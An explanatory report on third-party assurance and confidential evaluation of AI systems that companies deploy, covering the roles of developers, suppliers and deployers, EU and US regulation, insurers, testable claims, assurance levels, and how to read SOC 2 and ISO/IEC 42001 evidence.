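# Third-party assurance of AI deployed in companies, and the use of confidential evaluation

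## Why companies that deploy AI need evidence from outside

In third-party assurance of artificial intelligence (AI), an outside body gathers evidence about an AI system and draws a conclusion that other people can act on. Auditors have long checked company accounts, and laboratories have long tested food and consumer goods, but the AI assurance industry is young. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British market for all kinds of AI assurance at some 524 companies and about £1 billion in 2024, with third-party firms a fairly small part of it.

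Many potential customers for third-party assurance are companies that run AI systems built on models they did not train and cannot inspect. These companies are accountable for what the systems do.

### The parties and what each can see

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital buys an AI assistant from a medical software firm so that its ward doctors can ask it about drug interactions. The firm rents the assistant's language model from a large AI company rather than training its own, and adds instructions, a library of drug information and a screen for the doctors.

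The AI company is the developer, the software firm is the supplier and the hospital is the deployer. A testing firm that examines the assistant is the evaluator. The hospital's board, its insurer and the health regulator are relying parties, because they act on what the evaluator finds. One company can hold two of these roles, such as a developer that also supplies the finished product.

| Party | In the case | Can see | Cannot see unless someone shares it |
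|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI company | The model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), its training data, the developer's own tests | The wards, the patients, what doctors do with the answers |
| Supplier | Software firm | Its own instructions, drug library and code, and the model's replies | The weights and training data, and most of what follows an answer |
| Deployer | Hospital | Its patients, its staff's habits, the answers they receive | The weights and training data, and often the supplier's instructions |
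| Evaluator | Testing firm | Whatever its contract opens up | Everything else |
| Relying party | Board, insurer, regulator | A report, or a summary of one | The system and the testing |

Developers have reasons to keep information about their models private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that the weights of a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, that details of design and training would help competitors, and that a developer may prefer to be vague about which version of a model it is serving.

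Deployers give their views on AI assurance in interviews published in *The Missing Layer* by Fathom, an American nonprofit that accepts money from philanthropists but not from corporations. Fathom campaigns for state laws under which private "independent verification organizations" would check AI products against goals set by a government, and in 2026 it publicly praised Connecticut's legislature for passing a pilot programme of that kind. *The Missing Layer* quotes four people by name and gives no count of the others, so it is an advocate's selection of testimony, but it is still useful because few deployers discuss the subject in public.

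Dave Garland, who runs the investment arm of the National Association of Realtors, told Fathom that older industries must take on all the liability for systems "they neither control nor fully audit". Fathom adds that an injured customer sues the company whose name is on the product. The deployer does tend to be sued first, although contracts and courts can make another party pay. Fathom does not portray developers as villains, because they mostly cannot see the workflows, decisions and people that their models affect.

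A hospital can do a good deal to check its own AI. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, described using one language model to grade the output of another, requiring human sign-off and measuring error rates. But reviewers come to trust the machine too readily, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them. Nadkarni thought requiring outside auditors for everything would be unworkable, but he would keep them for high-risk decisions, where he sees them becoming close to standard.

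### A good model does not make a good system

Garland also complained that suppliers who build on a well-regarded model sell their own products as if the model's credibility validated them. He calls this the "engine vs. driver" problem and compares it to "saying a car is perfectly safe because it has a reliable engine" when the steering wheel is faulty.

The model is the trained network alone, which takes in text and produces text. The deployed system is the model plus the instructions, data, tools, permissions and human checks that one company uses with it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses the system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S is the scaffolding around it (instructions, memory, document search, user interface, tools) and C is the context (who uses it, for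 what, under whose oversight). A test of the model alone therefore doesn't show how the deployed system will behave, unless the scaffolding and context stay fixed or make no difference.

Their example could come from the hospital above. Two clinical assistants run the same model. One passes the doctor's question straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other has to collect the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. If a doctor asks both the same question about a drug interaction, the first answers and the second holds back until it has that information. Testing the model alone could not reveal this difference. The example is a thought experiment, so it proves only that such differences can exist, and their size would have to be measured.

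*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how scaffolds, the software built around a model, affect safety scores. It used 60,112 scored tests of six leading models as they stood in February 2026. The questions came from four safety benchmarks, which are fixed question sets with a scoring rule, covering bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold. Two of them, one that alternates reasoning with action and one that uses several AI agents, each lowered the average score by 0.8 of a percentage point, which was within the margin Gringras had set in advance as no real difference. The third, which splits a task among separate workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more bad answer in every 14. The splitting step often dropped the multiple-choice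 options from the question, so some of that fall may reflect the test's format more than the model's safety.

Suppliers can fairly point out that, on average, wrapping a model often changes little. But a hospital runs one particular combination of model and scaffold, and some combinations changed scores a lot. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse in the task-splitting scaffold than alone, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. He built his testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested, and asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

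Adding documents can also change a model's behaviour. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), the small open model Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time by itself and 7.9% of the time when given documents to draw on, even though the documents were harmless. That figure can't be assumed to hold for current models, but it gives the hospital a reason to test the assistant with its drug library attached. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) investigates the cause by changing one condition at a time: no documents, random documents, documents on the topic, and documents containing the exact answer.

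A supplier that switches AI models cannot assume that its safeguards, such as instructions to the model, will still work. In a trial with 180 transcripts, Vishwarupe and colleagues gave three models the same instructions for helping users check an answer. One model's score rose to the top of the scale, while another's did not change.

Tests of the model are still useful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the leading developers and does not cover companies that only deploy AI. But it argues that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. The hospital therefore needs evidence about the model, which it cannot produce, as well as evidence about the whole system in which it uses the model.

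### Why AI is harder to vouch for than ordinary software

Hospitals have bought software from other companies for decades. Fathom names three properties that make AI a harder case.

A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, because it usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw and because the developer may have replaced the model in between. Nadkarni complains that traditional assurance suits products that give "same inputs, same outputs, 100 times out of 100". If the drug assistant gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 200 tries, a tester who asks that question 50 times has a 78% chance of never seeing that answer.

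A language model is also opaque. A programmer with the source code of an ordinary dosage calculator can find the line that produced a wrong dose, but a language model has no such line, and even its developer cannot always reconstruct how it reached a given answer. Evaluators mostly have to infer how a system will behave from samples of its past behavior.

AI systems also increasingly act over many steps with little supervision at each one. If the assistant reads the chart, drafts an order and sends it to the pharmacy, a mistake in reading the chart can end up in the order. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. Nadkarni wants continuous controls for such agents, with monitoring of live output as well as checks before launch.

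### Evaluation, audit, certification and assurance

An evaluation is a designed test of how a model or system behaves. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that a benchmark only yields a score. By her definition, evaluators first decide what "good" means in the setting, then choose suitable tests and report the results in a form that engineers, lawyers and managers can use. A set of medical exam questions would give the hospital a benchmark score, but for an evaluation, its pharmacists might write questions like those doctors ask at three in the morning and decide beforehand which mistakes matter.

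An audit examines claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards bodies issue for this kind of work, the criteria must exist before the audit starts. An auditor could check whether the software firm updates its drug library every month, as it promises, without asking the assistant any questions.

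Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements. When a supplier makes the statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Neither is a legal guarantee by itself. A certificate for the supplier's data security also gives the hospital no evidence about how the product handles drug interactions.

Assurance is evidence and an independent conclusion that a relying party can base a decision on. Evaluations and audits can both supply the evidence. Accountants use the word "assurance" in much the same way. Under the Australian standard reproduced in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), a practitioner gives a conclusion to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject matter.

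The terms "audit" and "assurance" are used in different ways. The UK government counts the checks that developers and deployers run on themselves as assurance. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University say that an audit looks at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive, while assurance also covers the process behind the outcomes, runs through the whole life of the system and aims to improve it. They treat audits as one component of assurance, but acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. Brundage and colleagues, for example, include governance, company practices and continuous monitoring in their audits. A deployer comparing two proposals therefore learns more from the work each one lists than from whether it is called an audit or assurance.

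### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to the object being assessed. The object's provider or owner carries out a first-party assessment, someone with an interest in using the object carries out a second-party assessment, and someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object carries out a third-party assessment. For example, the software firm makes a first-party assessment when it tests its own assistant, and the hospital makes a second-party assessment when it tries the assistant before buying it.

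Hiring an outsider does not always make the work third-party. A consultant who acts for the software firm and under its control still does first-party work, and a consultant whom the hospital controls still does second-party work. Kim and colleagues set a looser standard. Their third party only has to be outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. Garland asks suppliers who advertise independent validation, "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?"

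Whether a test counts as first-party evidence also depends on which system is being assessed. The hospital is a user of the assistant that the firm sells, but it is the provider of the deployed system, which includes its own patient records, permissions and ward routines. Its insurer and regulator care about the deployed system, so to them the hospital's own tests are first-party evidence, however careful the staff who ran them.

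### Two meanings of confidential evaluation

Outside assessment means showing things to outsiders, and the phrase "confidential evaluation" has come to cover two different ways of limiting that.

In one form of confidential evaluation, the evaluator works with whatever access it has, and only a few people read the full findings. For developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the complete report to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

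The other concerns the test while it runs. An evaluator wants to hide its questions from the model's owner, because questions that leak into a model's training inflate its later scores, a problem known as contamination. The owner wants to hide the model's weights. Bucknall and colleagues describe this conflict using sets. P_M is what the owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. If P_E and R_M also overlap, each side needs something the other wants to hide, which Bucknall and colleagues call a mutual privacy problem.

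OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that, until recently, either the AI company had to hand over its model or the evaluator had to hand over its test. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot of double-blind evaluation, which is meant to hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the model's owner. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini model and Google could not see their test prompts, because the test ran inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer.

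An evaluation can keep its tests secret without keeping its findings secret, and vice versa. The partners in the Google pilot hid the tests and the model, then published a technical report. The hospital might instead agree every test question with its supplier and share the results only with its board. It also has to protect patient records, which belong to neither the developer nor the evaluator. When someone offers the hospital a "confidential evaluation", it has to ask what will be kept secret and from whom.

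## Deciding what must be shown, to whom, and how firmly

Before a company hires an evaluator, it needs to know who will rely on the findings and what that person has to decide. A board choosing whether to launch an AI system needs different evidence than a customer worried about its own data does, so a test that satisfies one may be useless to the other.

In this invented example, an insurance company sells home-contents and travel policies in the European Union and the United States, partly through banks that offer them to their own customers. Its AI agent handles 40,000 claims a month. The agent pays small claims (up to $1,000) by itself, refuses small claims that it judges the policy doesn't cover, and refers the rest to human staff. A supplier built the agent on a developer's language model, and the insurance company (the deployer) connected it to its customer records. The two most important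 failures would be disclosing another customer's data and refusing a valid claim.

### European regulators

The EU's AI Act distinguishes deployers from "providers", the companies that put an AI system on the market (the supplier, in the example). Most of the Act's requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, and most of those fall on providers.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, to assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Neither article requires a deployer to hire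 an outside evaluator, though outside evidence is useful, for instance to back up a company's rights assessment.

These duties don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because the European standards bodies twice missed the deadline for the technical standards that go with the Act. In October 2026 those bodies published one standard, on quality management at providers, and the rest are still in development. Until the rest appear, an auditor has few official criteria for checking a high-risk system.

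The invented company's agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III lists the assessment and pricing of life and health insurance risks but not the handling of travel or home-contents claims. A new use for the agent could change that. Mills (2026) warns in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers take on a provider's duties when they put their own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modify it, or repurpose a bought system for a high-risk use. A company that adapted its claims agent to set health insurance premiums would take on those duties. Even then, the Act lets providers check their own compliance for most of the uses in Annex III.

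### American bank supervisors

The banks that sell the insurance company's policies answer to examiners for the outside companies they work with. They therefore pass the examiners' questions on to the insurer, even though it isn't a bank.

In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined two other federal agencies in replacing their 2011 guidance on the risks of quantitative models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers how banks validate their models, including those they buy from suppliers. The agencies left out generative AI and AI agents, which they consider too new and too fast-changing, so the guidance applies to a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not to a chatbot that talks to them. The guidance isn't binding. According to the accounting firm KPMG (2026), examiners will criticise a bank only when it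 combines weak risk management with unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

The OCC filled part of this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) groups the matters for examiners to consider under six headings. One is "Assurance", meaning evidence that the controls on an AI system keep working, which covers testing, documentation, suppliers and internal audit. The OCC adds that uses with graver consequences "may warrant" more independent validation. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework is not enforceable and creates no new expectations for banks. Independent validation also needn't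 come from outside the bank. A separate team within the bank often does it, which under ISO/IEC's definitions would still be a first-party assessment.

Even so, bank examiners now ask about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions and risk tiers for examiners.

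The OCC's *Supplemental Examination Procedures for Risk Management of Third-Party Relationships* lists the documents that examiners may request from a bank about its suppliers in general, including external audit reports and independent reports on the third parties. No bank supervisor requires the insurance company to have its agent tested by outsiders, but a bank with such a report on file will have more to show its examiner. The bank could also require such a report before selling the company's policies. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), trade groups call on regulators to support standards and certification, presumably because one certificate that every bank accepted would save each of them a separate review.

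### Liability insurers

The insurance company also buys insurance to cover harm it does to others. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that since January American insurers have had standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms and is unrelated to the ISO that sets international standards.

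*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counts 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August and reports that "admitted" (state-licensed) insurers offer no replacement cover. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, but *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies. Most other policies don't mention AI at all, which is likely to lead to disputes over whether they cover a loss (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, expects broad exclusions to cause "real confusion and uncertainty". He has a commercial reason to dislike them, since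 brokers earn their living by arranging cover.

A good test report won't bring back cover that a policy excludes. The company first has to negotiate the exclusion away or buy separate cover, and evidence may help with that. The law firm behind ZwillGen's *No More “Trust Me, Bro”* (2025) lists what cyber and technology liability insurers increasingly ask their customers:

- how they tested the AI before launch, and how they monitor it afterwards
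- what guardrails and human review they have
- how they check a new model before switching to it
- what terms they have with the model's supplier, for example on keeping data

ZwillGen, a firm that advises companies on such matters, predicted that both premiums and a company's ability to get cover would come to depend on proof that these controls exist and work. A company can answer every question on the list from its own records, so it needs outside evidence only if its insurer requires it. Insurers have reason to want such evidence because, according to Fathom, they lack the loss history and third-party data that they use to price other risks.

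### Business customers, courts and the board

Business customers can require whatever evidence their suppliers will agree to provide in a contract. ZwillGen advises buyers of AI products to ask for an inventory of the models involved, the results of tests and simulated attacks, error rates for different groups of people, the sources of the training data, and a record of each model update. The insurance company could ask its supplier for these, and the banks could ask the insurance company. If a contract requires an outside report, the company needs one even if regulators don't require it.

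Some people will read the evidence only after something has gone wrong. ZwillGen expects courts to ask what the system did, which controls should have stopped it, which tests the company ran for that use, how it responded and whether it accepted risks it knew about. A report that finds a fault gives the company a chance to fix it, but if the company does nothing, an injured customer's lawyers may later use the report to show that it knew about the fault. Before ordering any tests, the company should therefore decide who will act on bad findings.

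There is little public evidence of what boards themselves ask for. Dave Garland, the investor for the National Association of Realtors, argued in an interview with Fathom that a board can't take a supplier's word for the safety of software that signs contracts or moves money. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests that a bank's board might set an appetite for AI risk, name the executives responsible and receive the results of assurance work. The laws and guidance described above don't require a board to order an outside test, but it may still want one because the executives reporting to it are often the people who chose the system.

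### Turning a worry into a testable claim

The board of the invented company might ask whether the agent is safe with customers' data. No test can answer that until someone says which agent, which customers and how safe. A testable claim has five parts: the system and version, the conditions of use, the type of failure, the tolerated rate, and the period of validity. (To keep it apart from the claims that customers send to the insurance company, it is best always to call it a testable claim.)

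The testable claim covers the whole deployed system, so it should cite a dated record of the set-up, including which parts of the customer database the agent can read. With that record, an evaluator can spot what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, meaning changes to the set-up around an unchanged model.

Conditions of use describe who uses the system and how. Customers writing in German may be treated differently from those writing in English, and a customer trying to trick the agent will get different answers from one who has lost a suitcase. For banks, the OCC framework is a helpful starting point. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it includes a written record of what an agent is for, what it isn't for, who can use it and when a human must step in.

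The type of failure needs a definition that two people could apply to the same case and reach the same answer. If the agent confirms to a stranger that a certain person is a customer, the insurance company should count that as a disclosure of personal data. Refusals are harder to define, because an agent can keep asking for more documents until the customer gives up, without ever formally refusing the claim. The definition of a refusal should therefore include claims left undecided for too long.

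The company should choose the failure rate it will tolerate, since an evaluator can measure how often the agent fails but has no special authority on how often is acceptable. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that risk management means knowing the risks, knowing how much risk one is willing to bear, and matching the two, and that it has never meant zero risk. No finite number of tests can prove that an agent will never disclose customers' data, though a board would naturally like to set that as the limit. A tolerated rate also does not excuse individual cases. Under European data protection law, a company may have to report even a single disclosure.

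A rate also needs a denominator. Suppose that 30,000 of the 40,000 monthly claims are small and that 27,000 of those are valid. If the agent wrongly refuses 135 of the valid small claims, its error rate on them is 0.5%. The same 135 errors are 0.34% of all claims. If the agent also refuses the 3,000 invalid small claims, the errors are 4.3% of its refusals. All three figures are correct, so a supplier could choose the second to make the agent look better and a critic the third to make it look worse. The first is the most useful to a customer with a valid small claim, because it gives that customer's chance of an unfair refusal.

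Finally, the period of validity stops the company from relying on old results after the system has changed. It needs an end date and a list of changes that make it expire early. The two testable claims could then read as follows.

> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, version 3.2 of the claims agent discloses a customer's personal data to someone with no right to it in at most 1 of every 100,000 insurance claims it handles. Personal data includes the fact that a person is a customer. The limit applies to this version with the model, instructions, tools and database permissions that the company recorded on 1 February 2027. It covers insurance claims in English or German through the website or app, as long as no more than 1 claimant in 1,000 is deliberately trying to obtain someone else's data. It lapses early if the company, the supplier or the developer changes any recorded part of the system.

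> From 1 March to 31 August 2027, version 3.2 of the claims agent refuses at most 1 in 200 valid insurance claims of $1,000 or less. The agent runs with the model, instructions, tools and database permissions that the company recorded on 1 February 2027. A claim is valid if two experienced claims handlers, working separately from the same file, would both pay it. Leaving a claim undecided for 30 days counts as a refusal. The limit applies to home-contents and travel claims made in English or German through the website or app, as long as the agent refers no more than 1 in 10 small claims to staff. It lapses early if the company, the supplier or the developer changes any recorded part of the system.

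At 40,000 claims a month, the first limit allows about five disclosures a year, or 0.4 a month. An evaluator can use its condition about dishonest claimants to decide what to test. One claimant in 1,000 is 40 a month, so even if honest customers never set off a disclosure, no more than 1 in 100 of those dishonest claimants may succeed. An evaluator can measure a rate of 1 in 100 far more easily than one failure in 100,000 ordinary claims, although the number of tests still needs to be worked out.

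The second testable claim caps referrals because the agent could otherwise meet the fairness limit while doing hardly any work, by passing every doubtful case to staff.

### How firmly: levels of assurance

A strict, testable claim can rest on weak evidence, so a relying party also needs to know how thoroughly the evaluator checked it. Accountants convey this through levels of assurance. Under ASAE 3000, the Australian assurance standard, practitioners give either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and they state the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the agent met its limit on refusals." For limited assurance, they do less work and accept more risk, and they state the conclusion negatively, as in "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the agent exceeded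 its limit." The negative conclusion is much weaker, because an evaluator who checks very little is unlikely to find a problem, but a hurried reader may miss the difference.

Brundage and colleagues extend this idea to AI with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels differ in what the auditor can see and how far the auditor must trust the company.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust |
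|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Replies from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about itself |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's inner workings; samples of training logs; incident records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
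| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The full inner workings of every model, and any process or decision in the company | That the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus the computing hardware, with unannounced inspections | Very little, beyond the absence of evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

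Brundage and colleagues call their cost figures very uncertain. When they published in January 2026, companies had already tried out AAL-1, and AAL-2 looked possible within months. AAL-3 looked very difficult, and AAL-4 looked infeasible. Their sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a certain dangerous ability. Accountants use the same negative form for limited assurance. At AAL-2, the auditor can make a positive statement, for example that it repeated the company's own tests and got the same results.

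The AAL scale is for developers of leading models, and parts of it don't fit a company that only uses one. An evaluator working for the invented insurance company could read the agent's instructions, its logs and its database permissions, and interview the claims staff. It could send questions to the language model but couldn't look inside it or study its training records, because the insurer has no right to see these either. The work would therefore never get past the scale's first level, however thorough it was. That rating would understate the strength of the evidence on refusals, which depends on claim files and policy wording far more than on the model's training. The scale also covers risks that matter little to the insurer, such as theft of the model's weights.

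The reasoning behind the scale is more useful to deployers than the levels themselves. Auditors at AAL-2 check that the model they examine is the one the company serves to its users, and the insurance company's evaluator should do the same with the agent. Brundage and colleagues also warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine a company's best-behaved system and overlook a riskier one. The insurance company might pay for an excellent test of its claims agent while a neglected website chatbot reads the same customer records.

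The AAL scale also deals with only one company that might mislead an auditor, the developer. With a deployed system, the supplier and the deployer might do so too, and which of the three matters most depends on the relying party. The insurance company's board will worry mainly about the supplier and the developer, while a bank will worry about the insurance company too. A list of what the evaluator checked directly and what it accepted on each company's word can therefore be more useful to a deployer than a level. In a report on disclosure, for example, the evaluator might say that it inspected the database permissions itself, relied on the supplier's statement that the agent carries no memory from one customer to the next, and relied on the developer's statement that the model stayed the same during the tests. A bank could then ask the supplier for proof that the agent carries no memory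 between customers, without repeating the whole evaluation.

### Matching effort to risk

A large company may use AI in hundreds of places, and testing them all to the same depth would be unreasonable. Nadkarni's view that outside auditors for every use would be unworkable comes from running AI in a hospital system, where many uses are clinical. Steve Abbott, who handles government affairs at the payroll firm Gusto, similarly told Fathom that the riskier an activity is to a person or to the system, the more supervision it needs.

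Ranking the uses is harder. The OCC advises its examiners to look at the consequences, how much power to act the bank has given the AI, and how closely people supervise it. By those criteria, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's summary adds further factors, including whether anyone can reverse a decision and how sensitive the data is.

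These factors separate the two failures in the example. A wrong refusal harms the customer, but the company can reverse it and pay if somebody notices, and it employs people who are good at spotting wrong refusals. If the average small claim is $300, then 135 wrong refusals a month keep about $490,000 a year from customers, roughly the price that Brundage and colleagues put on a single AAL-1 audit. It would be hard to justify spending that much just to count them. The company could instead have its own experienced staff decide a sample of files again. Because staff who choose their own files may choose easy ones, it could pay an outsider a smaller sum to choose the sample and check their work.

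Nobody can reverse a disclosure of customer records, and an insurance company is unlikely to employ people with the skill at attacking AI systems needed to find the weaknesses that lead to one. Money for a full outside test is therefore better spent on the agent's access to those records. An internal tool that summarises meeting notes and has no access to customer records could do without an outside tester.

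The company that pays for the testing also decides which uses are risky, and it saves money whenever it calls one low-risk. Brundage and colleagues accept lower levels of assurance where a mistaken audit would do less harm, but they want higher levels where a company has strong incentives to cut corners, and a company that ranks the risk of its own systems has such an incentive. Risk is also harder to rank when volume is high, because a decision that looks trivial on its own can affect thousands of people when an agent makes it 40,000 times a month. The company can limit the problem at little expense by showing an outsider the full list of its AI uses, including those it has decided not to test, and asking which rankings look wrong.

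## Reading the reports and certificates a supplier already has

Suppliers that sell AI to large companies usually keep reports and certificates ready for buyers who ask for evidence. A deployer can read them with little effort, and they may settle part of a testable claim before the deployer pays an evaluator.

Suppose the insurance company asks its supplier for whatever evidence it has about the claims agent. The supplier sends four documents:

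- a SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to 30 September 2026
- an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for "the development and operation of AI software for insurers"
- an AIUC-1 certificate, dated November 2026, for version 3.0 of the agent
- the system card that the developer published with the language model

Real suppliers hold similar collections. Fieldguide (2026), whose AI platform serves audit and advisory firms, announced in May that it had added an AIUC-1 certificate to its SOC 2 Type 2 report and ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

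The insurance company needs to know whether version 3.2 of the agent, connected to the company's customer records, discloses personal data or refuses valid claims. None of the four documents covers that exact system, so the company has to work out how closely each one applies.

### Six questions to ask of any document

1. What did the assessor examine? It could be a whole company, one department, a model or a finished product.
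2. Which version was it, and in what set-up? A test of version 3.0 with invented customers is weaker evidence about version 3.2 with real ones.
3. When did the work take place? The date on the cover may be months after the last test.
4. Against which criteria? "Passed" means little without the pass mark, and some standards change several times a year.
5. Who did the work, and who paid? The supplier nearly always pays, as companies do for audits of their accounts. It is more worrying if the assessor also helped to build what it assessed, which is one of the things that rules on independence are meant to prevent.
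6. What did the assessor leave out? Exclusions often sit in an appendix, along with the names of subcontractors whose work nobody checked.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Avani Desai (2026) gives buyers similar advice. She warns that if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system. The advice is sound, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and she gains if buyers become choosier about who does them.

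With those answers, the reader can look for evidence of behaviour, meaning a record of what the AI did when given a task. Useful evidence includes the number of attempts and failures, and the definition of a failure. A document without such counts may still be good evidence about the supplier as an organisation. The company should ask for full reports, because it can answer few of the six questions from a logo on a website or a one-page certificate. Suppliers usually share a full SOC 2 report only with buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

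### SOC 2 reports

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created the SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report for companies that handle other companies' data. Licensed accountants use the SOC 2 criteria to assess controls over an organisation's information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A control is a measure that prevents or catches problems, such as a rule that a manager must approve anyone's access to customer records.

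The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier decides which of the others to add. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. The opinion provides reasonable assurance, the stronger of the two levels that accountants use.

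A SOC 2 report can run to a hundred pages, but the insurance company can find most of what it needs in four places. The supplier's description of its system should mention the claims agent by name, because some suppliers get a report on an older product and show it to buyers of a newer one. The list of subcontractors shows whose controls the accountant left out. Suppliers may legitimately exclude subcontractors' controls, and the language model's developer is likely to be one of the subcontractors excluded. Another list gives the controls that customers must run themselves, such as cancelling the accounts of staff who leave. If the insurance company neglects those, the supplier's own controls may not work as described. The table of test results shows exceptions, which are cases where a control failed a test. An accountant can give a favourable opinion overall and still report that, for example,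 2 of 25 sampled software changes lacked approval.

All of this can be in order while the agent misbehaves. Suppose a man opens a chat on the insurance company's website, gives his former wife's policy number and date of birth, and claims to have lost a confirmation email. The agent tells him her new address. The database releases the record because the agent has permission to read it. The connection is encrypted, the log records the lookup, and an engineer properly approved the agent's latest update. Every control works and the accountant's opinion is correct, but the agent's failure is in deciding whom to tell, which the accountant never tested.

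The processing integrity category relates more closely to the agent's behaviour, because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A supplier that includes it might list a control that requires staff to recheck a sample of the agent's decisions every month. The accountant would normally check that staff did the rechecks and that someone followed up on errors, but would not reassess the insurance claims. The insurance company would learn more from the staff's own error counts, which it can request.

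The SOC 2 report does help with parts of the testable claim on disclosure. It can show whether the supplier keeps each client's data separate and which employees can read that data. Evidence that the supplier approves and records each change also makes it more believable that "version 3.2" refers to one fixed system.

The quality of these reports varies with the accountant who writes them. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the criteria for SOC 2 reports, with comments on the draft due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it separately proposed changes to how a report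 must describe the supplier's system (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A management system is the set of policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A certified company must have an AI policy, name people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds.

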